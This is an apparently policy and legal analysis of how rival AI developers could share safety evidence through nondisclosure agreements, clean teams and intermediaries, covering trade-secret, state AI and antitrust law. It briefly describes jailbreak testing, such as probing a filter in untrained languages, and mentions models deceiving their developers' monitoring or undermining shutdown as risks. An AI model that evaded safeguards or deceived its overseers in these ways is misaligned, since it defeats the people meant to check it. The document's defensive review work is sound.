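# Confidential intermediaries and clean teams for sharing safety information between rival AI developers

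## What reviewers need to see and what a developer needs to protect

Frontier developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each tests its own models for dangerous abilities, builds its own safeguards and publishes its own account of how well they work. In peer review, people with comparable expertise, including staff of rival developers, would examine that account and the work behind it and report what they find. But a developer is often least willing to show its evidence to the people best able to check it.

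Rivals in other industries have faced the same problem, and they sign nondisclosure agreements, pool their statistics, or use an intermediary, a person or body that receives confidential information from one firm and controls what reaches the others. A clean team is an intermediary made up of a small named group, kept out of commercial decisions, that may see a rival's sensitive information but pass on only screened conclusions. Whether any of these arrangements would suit AI developers depends on what a reviewer has to see and what the developer stands to lose by showing it.

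### Checking a safety claim

Reviewers would look at a developer's dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can help with tasks such as building a weapon. They would also look at the developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering what goes in and out of it, and at what the developer did when those safeguards failed. In each case, they would check whether the evidence supports the developer's public claims.

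Suppose Developer A says that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous biology requests, and Developers B and C agree to check. B and C would want to know who wrote the test requests, whether those requests resemble what a determined person would type, and whether the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They would also want to know whether a half-answer counts as a block and whether the tests ran on the same model and filters that customers use.

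If A tried 300 requests and blocked every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and A may ban the account long before the hundredth. In that case, B and C also need to know about the bans and any cases where A noticed the attempts too late.

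Public documents may not give reviewers enough to judge a developer's security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it scored the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons for not publishing some of this information, since disclosing security practices can weaken them and a company may lack the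 authority to disclose, on its own, information shared with governments or other companies. The scores predate the first state disclosure laws and are a poor guide to current practice, but it still takes access to private records to determine whether a zero reflected poor security or only a lack of disclosure.

Developers already share some information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the members of this industry body (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their own defenses or evaluations, and the list does not include judging another member's safety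 claims.

### Sorting the information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a starting point for deciding what can be shared. It concerns government AI safety institutes and judges potentially useful information by two criteria: whether it includes proprietary material, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. Evaluation standards and incident definitions pass easily. Detailed test methods are a gray area, as are test results once a model is released. Pre-release test results, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, and model weights should be shared with trusted allies at most.

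Rival firms change the sorting, because they can use things that a foreign institute cannot. For A's biology claim it comes out roughly like this:

| Information | Do B and C need it? | What B and C could gain as rivals | Danger to the public if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text (A's published safety procedures) | Yes, as the yardstick | Nothing new | None |
| Test results | Yes | Little after release; before release, a preview of A's next product | Some: results can point to a model's dangerous strengths |
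| Test methods | Yes, in detail | Months of saved work | High, where they show how to draw out dangerous answers |
| Safeguard designs | Mostly | Better filters at lower cost | High: a map for evading them |
| Incident records | Yes | Knowledge of A's weak spots and unhappy customers | High until A fixes the flaw |
| Release dates | Hardly | A chance to time their own launches | None |
| Training methods | Rarely | A great deal | Some |
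| Model weights | No, but they need to query the model | Nearly everything | Very high |

Release dates and training methods are easy to protect, since B and C can mostly do without them. An intermediary can set a deadline for the review without telling B when A plans to release the model. But if A's claim rests on having removed dangerous biology from the training data, reviewers need the records of that removal, though not the rest of the training method. Model weights are also easier to protect than they seem. B and C need to question the model at length, perhaps with the filters switched off so that they can see what the filters block, but they do not need a copy of the weights.

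A review will stall over test methods, safeguard designs and incident records. A could refuse to share any of this information and invite B and C to attack the model without it. Such blind attacks are useful because a success proves a flaw regardless of A's documentation, but a failure proves much less. A reviewer who knows that A tuned its filter on English text will try another language first, while a reviewer who doesn't know may never try one. But an attacker would most like to learn that same fact. Thurnherr points out that evaluators often need special methods to bring out a dangerous capability, and that those methods would also help someone misuse the model.

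A also cannot hand over the safety material and keep back the commercial material, because the two overlap. Research that makes a system safer tends to make it more reliable too, as Thurnherr observes. For example, a filter that stops a would-be poisoner but not a biology student is a safeguard that also gives customers a reason to prefer A.

### How a trade secret can disappear

US federal law protects much of this material as trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) cover all forms of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, processes and code, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the second condition referred to "the public" rather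 than to people who could profit. Under the current wording, a filtering technique that every frontier developer already knows is probably not A's trade secret, even if nobody else knows it.

A's test prompts, filter settings and incident analyses could all qualify as trade secrets. So could information that a person has only memorized. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, includes facts that an employee memorizes on the job. That instruction concerns a firm's own employees, but the same problem arises when a reviewer from B remembers what they saw at A's offices, even if they take nothing on paper.

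An owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data in order to register pesticides, and the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it in judging other companies' applications. The Court said it made no difference that Monsanto could still use the data itself, because the value lay in rivals not having it.

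Monsanto's claims then depended on what the government had promised at the time of each submission. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data designated as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could amount to a taking of property. Monsanto lost its claims over earlier data because the government had made no express promise. It also lost on later data because it had submitted them after the statute warned what the agency might disclose or use.

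The case was about the government's duty to compensate, so it does not directly govern a review among private firms, but A can draw two warnings from it. Calling information "safety data" does not stop it from being a trade secret, and the promise has to exist before the information changes hands. If B's staff first sign an agreement to keep the information secret or limit its use, the U.S. Code treats later disclosure or use without A's consent as misappropriation. A contract term that limits what a recipient may do with information, apart from whom they may tell, is called a use restriction.

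Even so, the statute allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. If B launches a suspiciously similar filter a year after visiting A, B will say that its engineers thought of it themselves, and that may well be true.

### What three state laws already compel

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require developers to make some of this information public. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They focus on "catastrophic risk", which clearly covers A's claim because it includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

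| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

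The dates and figures come from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws require a large developer to publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also prohibit the developer from making materially false statements about any of this.

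The public gets summaries. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its own models go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated account of incidents each year. New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. So a reader in California can learn that developer A assessed biological risk and, in outline, what it concluded. A can keep the test prompts, the filter's design and its account of last spring's near miss private.

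The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. It lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and the state also receives the redacted copy.

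This is already a form of confidential review, but it covers only compliance. The auditor reports on whether A has substantially done what the law requires, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could therefore find A fully compliant with a framework that B's biologists would consider weak. Latham & Watkins also expect a small pool of auditors at first, because traditional auditors may lack the AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Much of the missing expertise is presumably at the other developers.

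### Four reasons for holding back

Developers have four separate reasons for keeping the rest private, and these call for different remedies. A company has some incentive to blur them, since citing security sounds better than admitting that it wants to avoid embarrassment.

The most obvious risk for a developer is losing a competitive advantage. If developer B learns how developer A's filter works, B saves the cost of inventing its own. Confidentiality duties, use restrictions and careful selection of reviewers all help, because the harm depends on who learns what, and at which firm.

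Antitrust risk is different because even a strict confidentiality agreement does not remove it. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and the concern is greatest for competitively sensitive information, which includes prices, costs, launch plans and anything else that could help them coordinate or weaken competition.

A also has to consider lawsuits and investigations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties or legal liability, and new statutes give them grounds for that fear. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties against a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A memo in which B and C conclude that A skipped a step in its framework would be very useful to the attorney general. A reviewer's finding could also start the 72-hour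 reporting period, which begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The definition of such an incident is narrow, so a leaky biology filter that has led to no harm would not meet it, though a model that deceives its developer's monitoring outside a test might. Exemption from public-records requests does not by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit, and whether legal privilege could do so is a separate question.

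The last reason is danger to the public, which would remain even if A, B and C had no commercial interests. A working method for getting biological-weapons advice out of A's model is dangerous whoever has it. Contracts are weak protection because paying damages does not make leaked information secret again, and B could be hacked even if it is honest. A can reduce the risk by showing the details to fewer people, on its own machines, and fixing the flaw before describing it more widely.

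### Four tests for any arrangement

An arrangement for sharing safety information between rivals has to answer four questions:

1. Can the reviewers see enough to judge the claim?
2. Can a rival exploit whatever leaks?
3. Is the arrangement lawful?
4. Does a bad finding have consequences?

Publication under the state laws does well on leaks and legality but badly on access, because B and C cannot evaluate A's filter from a summary. Developers face consequences for false statements, missing documents and departures from the framework, but not for a framework that was too weak to begin with. The Illinois audit greatly improves access while keeping the purpose narrow.

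The tests conflict. Every extra document that helps B and C judge the claim could also leak. Consequences make A more guarded, because a firm that expects a fine will show its reviewers as little as it can. B gains if a harsh report delays A's product, but it also has a reason to be lenient if A will review B next year. An intermediary that filters what B learns about A does not remove either motive.

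The question about consequences is probably the easiest to neglect, because an arrangement can look complete without an answer to it. Suppose B and C discover that A's safeguards fail when the request is in Portuguese. The arrangement might allow them to tell A's board, a regulator or the public, or A might have agreed in advance to delay the release. If they can only write A a confidential letter, A can release the model anyway and announce that two competitors reviewed it.

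## What competition law lets rivals tell each other

Whether rivals may review each other's safety work depends mainly on antitrust law. In the United States, the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement. A developer that delays a model because its own tests went badly has not broken Section 1, even if the delay harms customers as much as one arranged with a rival would.

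The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Customers and competitors can also sue, and courts normally triple their damages. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). So a developer can still be sued even if the federal administration is friendly to it.

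### Outright illegality and the rule of reason

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, which means the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed but not that it did any harm. The main ones are agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Good motives are no defense, because judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they cause harm.

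Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. In *Ohio v American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out the order of argument. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

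Safety alone may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. Defendants may argue that their agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is dangerous. This is a problem for AI developers, who usually justify cooperation by saying that competition pushes them to cut corners. They would do better to argue that a review gives customers a safer product and a safety claim they can trust.

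Telling a rival something is different from agreeing to act together, because each firm still makes its own decisions afterwards. In *United States v United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging even price information is not illegal per se and can sometimes make a market more competitive. But an exchange can break the law if it weakens competition, which is most likely when there are few sellers and the information is recent, detailed and about the future. An exchange can also be evidence of a hidden agreement. If one developer tells another its launch date and the second then moves its own launch, a jury may conclude that they agreed on the change.

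### Sharing a jailbreak and sharing a launch date

Suppose B finds a prompt that gets past its own biology filter, suspects that it also works on the models of A and C, and sends it to both. This is about as legally safe as an exchange between rivals can be. The prompt contains no information about prices or plans, and A and C can each fix the flaw, ignore it or advertise that they fixed it first. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such work would probably survive a rule-of-reason challenge. B would run into trouble if it attached conditions, such as a promise that nobody will mention the flaw in advertising.

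Now suppose A sends B the biology test results for an unreleased model, with a note that the model launches on March 3. B can use the date to bring forward its own launch or to delay a price cut until A's model is out. Felstead lists projected release dates among the details that could help rivals coordinate without agreeing to. Sharing the date is also hard to defend at the last step of the rule of reason, because B could have judged the results without it.

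Removing the date solves only part of the problem. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer sensitive information that nobody meant to share. If A's model is suddenly much better at planning laboratory work, B can guess that it is better at other things too. B can also guess from an urgent request for review that a launch may be near. Besides leaving the date with an intermediary, A could share the results only with people at B who have no say over products or prices. Merging companies use clean teams for much the same purpose before a deal closes.

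### Pausing when a rival's model fails

The third case is an agreement that B and C will stop work if A's model fails a test. Here the firms are agreeing on what to produce, and their exchange of test results is secondary.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). An evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and ones like it, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. They investigate, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each:

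| Version | What the developers promise | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | Considerable: courts may treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when its own model or a rival's fails | Substantial, but with a respectable argument for the rule of reason |
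| Pausing requirement | They do what a law or regulation demands | None from complying |

The mutual auditor is the most interesting version for peer review because the auditor is an intermediary. Developers A, B and C each sign a contract with the auditor, but not with each other. If A's failure obliges B to stop work, however, the separate contracts have much the same effect as a single agreement to limit output, and Felstead doubts that separating them would hide this from a court.

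The developers' best argument would rest on *NCAA v Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college football's television restrictions because teams have to agree on some rules for a league to exist. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, could help developers make a similar case. The analogy is weak, though, because A can sell a model without B's promise to pause, whereas a football team needs opponents. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason, so developers could avoid the per se rule and lose anyway.

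Most of this risk comes from the promise to pause, and a peer review can work without one. The auditor could test every developer's models, report each failure to the developer concerned and perhaps to a regulator, and warn the others about the technique that exposed the flaw. Each developer would then decide for itself what to do. The drawback is that there would be less assurance that a bad finding has consequences.

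Developer A could restore some of the consequences by committing in its published safety framework to delay a release if outside reviewers find a flaw of a certain severity. New York's RAISE Act would then allow penalties if A ignored its own rule. This commitment is much closer to a decision A makes alone than a promise to B and C would be. It becomes risky again if the three firms negotiate the wording together, or if staff from B and C can trigger the delay, because A's competitors would then be helping to decide when A can sell. An independent panel should decide whether a flaw is severe enough to trigger the delay, with B's and C's specialists giving it technical evidence.

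### Guidance that firms no longer have

Until December 2024, firms planning a collaboration could look to guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC had issued jointly in 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason even to a normally forbidden kind of agreement if it was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project that improved efficiency. The agencies would also presume a collaboration lawful, without looking into its circumstances, if it fell within a "safety zone". One zone covered collaborators with no more than 20% of the market between them. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

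The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, having dropped a separate safety zone for surveys of pooled data the year before. Felstead thinks the market-share zones would not have helped frontier developers much, so losing them probably matters little. A group that includes most of the leading developers would have over 20% of the market and might leave fewer than three rivals outside. Losing the general method matters more, because lawyers could use it to judge how the government would approach an arrangement outside the zones.

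The agencies have since consulted on replacement guidance but evidently have not settled the matter for AI. The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in mid-November, were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, have a long chapter on information exchange that is more detailed than anything now in force in the US, and in some ways stricter. EU law distinguishes between conduct that restricts competition "by object", where the authorities do not have to prove any effects, and conduct that restricts it only in effect. The guidelines treat exchanges about future prices, commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers as restrictions by object. A single disclosure by one firm can be enough,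 because the Commission presumes that a competitor who receives such information and stays active in the market will take it into account. But the guidelines also endorse clean teams and independent third parties as ways to limit what reaches competitors.

Sharing A's test results with a launch date attached would therefore be riskier in the EU than in the US. A safety purpose does not exempt rivals from competition law in the EU either. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning. The carmakers had legitimately worked together on the technology, but had also reached an understanding not to clean exhaust better than the law required. Developers who agree on a common safeguard should leave each other free to exceed it and to tell customers when they do.

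### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, a bill that would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presents the bill chiefly as a defense against Chinese espionage and lists Google among its supporters. The sponsors are especially concerned about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. In a summary titled *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Schiff's office gives the example of Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models.

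The bill's text goes well beyond espionage. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines six kinds of covered risk. An AI system might:

- fall into the hands of a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) in a way that threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
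- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- undermine the ability of developers, auditors or governments to oversee it or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

A's biology safeguards fit the second item, but a review of whether A's chatbot encourages self-harm or gives dangerous medical advice would not obviously fit any item. A firm would have to rely on existing law for that kind of review, so it might have to split its review program in two if it wanted the exemption.

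For covered risks, the bill would let private parties exchange "information or assistance" in good faith. "Assistance" includes personnel as well as software, hardware and data, so B could lend A a biologist. The permitted purposes include evaluation and testing as well as preventing harm, which would let a firm check a rival's safeguards and not only warn it about an attack. But safety must be the exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the activity serving any other. The bill would not protect price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Launch dates are not on that list, but a firm that shared one would have to explain why a reviewer needed it for security, which would usually be difficult.

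Under the bill, the recipient, B, also loses the exemption unless it uses A's information for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. The bill does not describe these controls. A signed use restriction would presumably be the minimum, and a separate team with its own files would be stronger evidence of compliance. If A shared the information in good faith, it would seem to keep its own protection even if B broke the rules. In a mutual review, however, every developer receives information, so each would have to meet the recipient's conditions.

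The exemption is an affirmative defense, so it would not stop anyone from suing. The developers would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. They would want records from the time of the exchange showing who asked for each item and why. Those records could also help a plaintiff with a different kind of claim against A, since the bill covers only antitrust law.

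A separate clause would let firms agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI if they first give written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, stating the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to observe a waiting period. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, and the government could use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction.

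A court could grant one if the firms failed to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. The second ground would allow the familiar argument that a pause by American developers may increase the danger if a Chinese developer does not pause. The bill does not specify how a court would weigh that argument.

The mutual auditor is also hard to fit into this clause. A, B and C would sign up before anyone knew which model would fail or how, so they could not yet name a specific risk. To be cautious, they would notify the department when they joined the scheme and again before each pause, and each later notice would have to go out quickly.

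### The attempt to use the defense bill

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, drafted an earlier version of the exemption in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defense policy bill. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), lists almost the same risks as the Senate bill but gives the agencies more power. Firms would have to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General of any planned delay, and either could remove the protection by determining that the firms were acting in bad faith or engaging in unreasonable anticompetitive acts. The Senate bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Attorney General to go to court.

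Senators made more progress, at least for a time. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. There is no confirmation that the exemption survived them. The last of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, is called "Other Matters" and could easily include an unrelated measure. A firm's lawyers should check the enacted text, and the firm should plan on having no exemption until they find one. The standalone bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

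### The dispute over an exemption

Exemptions became a public controversy when the bill was seven weeks old. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

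OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but disagreed about the waiver, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Whether he or Amodei is right depends on the kind of work. Altman's view fits Felstead's analysis of testing and incident sharing, and it has a small precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models without an exemption. Amodei's caution makes more sense for a joint slowdown, which is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal per se.

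The Trump administration was hostile to an exemption from the start. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation keeps new competitors out, and an exemption then lets the established firms stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration made much the same charge later in the autumn, after companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

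Established firms in many industries have used safety rules to keep out rivals, so it is reasonable to suspect established AI developers of doing the same. The suspicion is less convincing for the state AI laws now in force or about to be, because their heaviest duties fall on the incumbents. It is also weak for an exchange of jailbreaks, which would make it no harder for a new company to enter the market unless the incumbents refused to let it join the exchange.

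Like the administration, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opposed such an exemption, telling a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse, though they wanted to find a proper structure for safety talks while Washington lacked leadership on the issue.

On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are in Florida and California and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Huamani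 reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, to lobbying for regulation, or to asking for an exemption. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Three executives publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, and Amodei had asked the government to clear the way for the discussions. In *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that such a case cannot proceed on parallel conduct alone. But public statements can contribute to an agreement, and the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies did slow down afterwards. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the companies will have spent time and money defending a suit based on a few posts and an essay. That will likely make their legal departments more nervous about peer review, although the suit does not challenge the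 exchange of safety information.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about the hardest version of the problem, an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful, and several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department comments on a specific plan. One, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, objected that agencies should not trade off competition against safety at all, but still wanted guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. Another also favored guidance but had little confidence in today's agencies.

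For peer review, there is a good case for relying on guidance rather than an exemption. Most of what reviewers would do is probably lawful already, and guidance on a specific plan would resolve much of the remaining doubt. Guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit, as the exemption's supporters correctly point out. The Schiff–Banks bill could not stop one either, but it would give the defendants a better chance of winning.

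### Choices open to a firm now

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. These are the main routes for a developer that wants rivals to review its safeguards:

| Route | What it can cover | Protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Publishing tests, inviting outside auditors, delaying one's own release | Strong, because there is no agreement with a rival | Rivals may not reciprocate |
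| Exchanging technical information with safeguards | Jailbreaks, test methods, incident reports | No immunity, but a good case under the rule of reason | Suits by anyone, with triple damages |
| Notifying a joint research venture | Joint testing and research under a written contract | Rule of reason guaranteed; actual damages only | Pauses and most commercial information |
| Working through a standards body | Common tests and definitions | Similar, for the body's standards work | Judging a particular firm's product |
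| Business review letter | Nearly any specific plan | A statement of what the Justice Department now intends | Private and state suits; a change of mind |
| Following a legal requirement | Whatever the law demands, including a pause | Complete, within the requirement | Few such requirements exist |

The third route, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, is the most underrated. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts, and it counts testing and the exchange of research information as research. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount, and partners who win may be able to recover their legal fees. Felstead thinks that designing and running joint attack tests, or exchanging benchmarks for how well models resist attack, would probably qualify.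 The law excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices, marketing and distribution unless the venture reasonably needs them, and it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a partner's products. So it could cover B's and C's tests of A's filter, but not an agreement to hold back the model.

A business review letter would add some comfort. The firms describe their plan, and the Justice Department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if they go ahead. It normally publishes the request and the reply, so A would have to describe the review in terms it was willing to make public. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked for letters because a refusal to answer could leave them worse off, with an official who now knows about the plan. A favorable letter also reflects only what the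 department intends at the time, which could change quickly. Earlier in 2026, for example, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, as Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported.

Felstead also mentions Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President approve voluntary agreements with industry for national defense and can give participants a defense against antitrust claims. Using it would require the President's support, and the current President has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

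For A's biology review, the sensible approach is to sign a written research contract, file a notification under the 1993 law, and then request a letter on any part that still worries the lawyers. The contract should leave out prices and launch dates, restrict unreleased results to people who need them, and state plainly that A alone decides when to release its model.

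## Sharing directly under a nondisclosure agreement

The simplest way to run the biology review is for A to give its material directly to B and C. All three would first sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information secret and, usually, to use it only for an agreed purpose. Felstead argues that direct relationships between developers allow deeper collaboration than an industry body does, including binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. One developer's testers may also notice problems that another's overlook out of familiarity.

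Most NDAs are between firms that do different things, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. But reviewers from B and C would spend the rest of their time on the same research as A, so many standard clauses need changing.

### Clauses for firms doing the same research

An NDA can cover everything A discloses or only what A marks as confidential. Marking prevents later arguments about what was covered, but an engineer explaining a filter at a whiteboard may forget to mark anything, so A should be able to confirm spoken disclosures in writing within a few weeks. Most NDAs also exclude information that is public, that the recipient already knew or that it developed independently. These exclusions matter here because B has its own biology filter and could honestly say that it already knew much of what A showed it. Before the review, B should leave a dated copy of its filter work with an outside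 lawyer. The copy would help B if it were falsely accused of using A's information, and help A if B mistakenly claimed to have invented something it learned from A.

The use restriction should name the task, which is to check whether A's safeguards block dangerous biology requests. "Evaluating A's technology" is too vague, since B could evaluate the technology to copy it. The contract should also forbid B to train a model on A's documents or on the answers of A's model. But a ban on every other use would go too far. If B's reviewers find that Portuguese requests get past A's filter, they will want to check B's filter for the same flaw, and the public is safer if they do. The agreement can let B use what it learns about flaws to fix its own products while forbidding it to use A's designs. This distinction will be hard to apply whenever A's design is the obvious fix.

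A will want a list of B's reviewers by name, so that it can object to individuals and knows whom to ask after a leak. The list should leave out anyone who sets prices or plans launches. Clean teams take this separation much further. Choosing among the researchers is harder, because the person at B best able to judge A's filter is probably the one who builds B's own filter.

A residuals clause lets the recipient's staff keep using whatever they remember without notes or other aids. Technology companies often ask for one, and B has a good argument for it. Its engineers cannot unlearn what they saw, and without the clause A could challenge whatever they build for years afterward. But the clause might give away everything that matters to A, because the valuable part of a filter can be a single idea that is easy to remember, such as which of the model's internal signals to monitor. Some versions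 exclude anything a reviewer memorized on purpose, but deliberate memorization is nearly impossible to prove.

On balance, the contract for a peer review should leave out the residuals clause for safeguard designs and test methods. B can protect itself by sending reviewers who won't work on filters for about six months afterwards. The contract also has to address B's AI agents, because if a reviewer pastes A's test method into B's own model, the text may be kept outside human memory, in logs, an agent's saved notes or training data.

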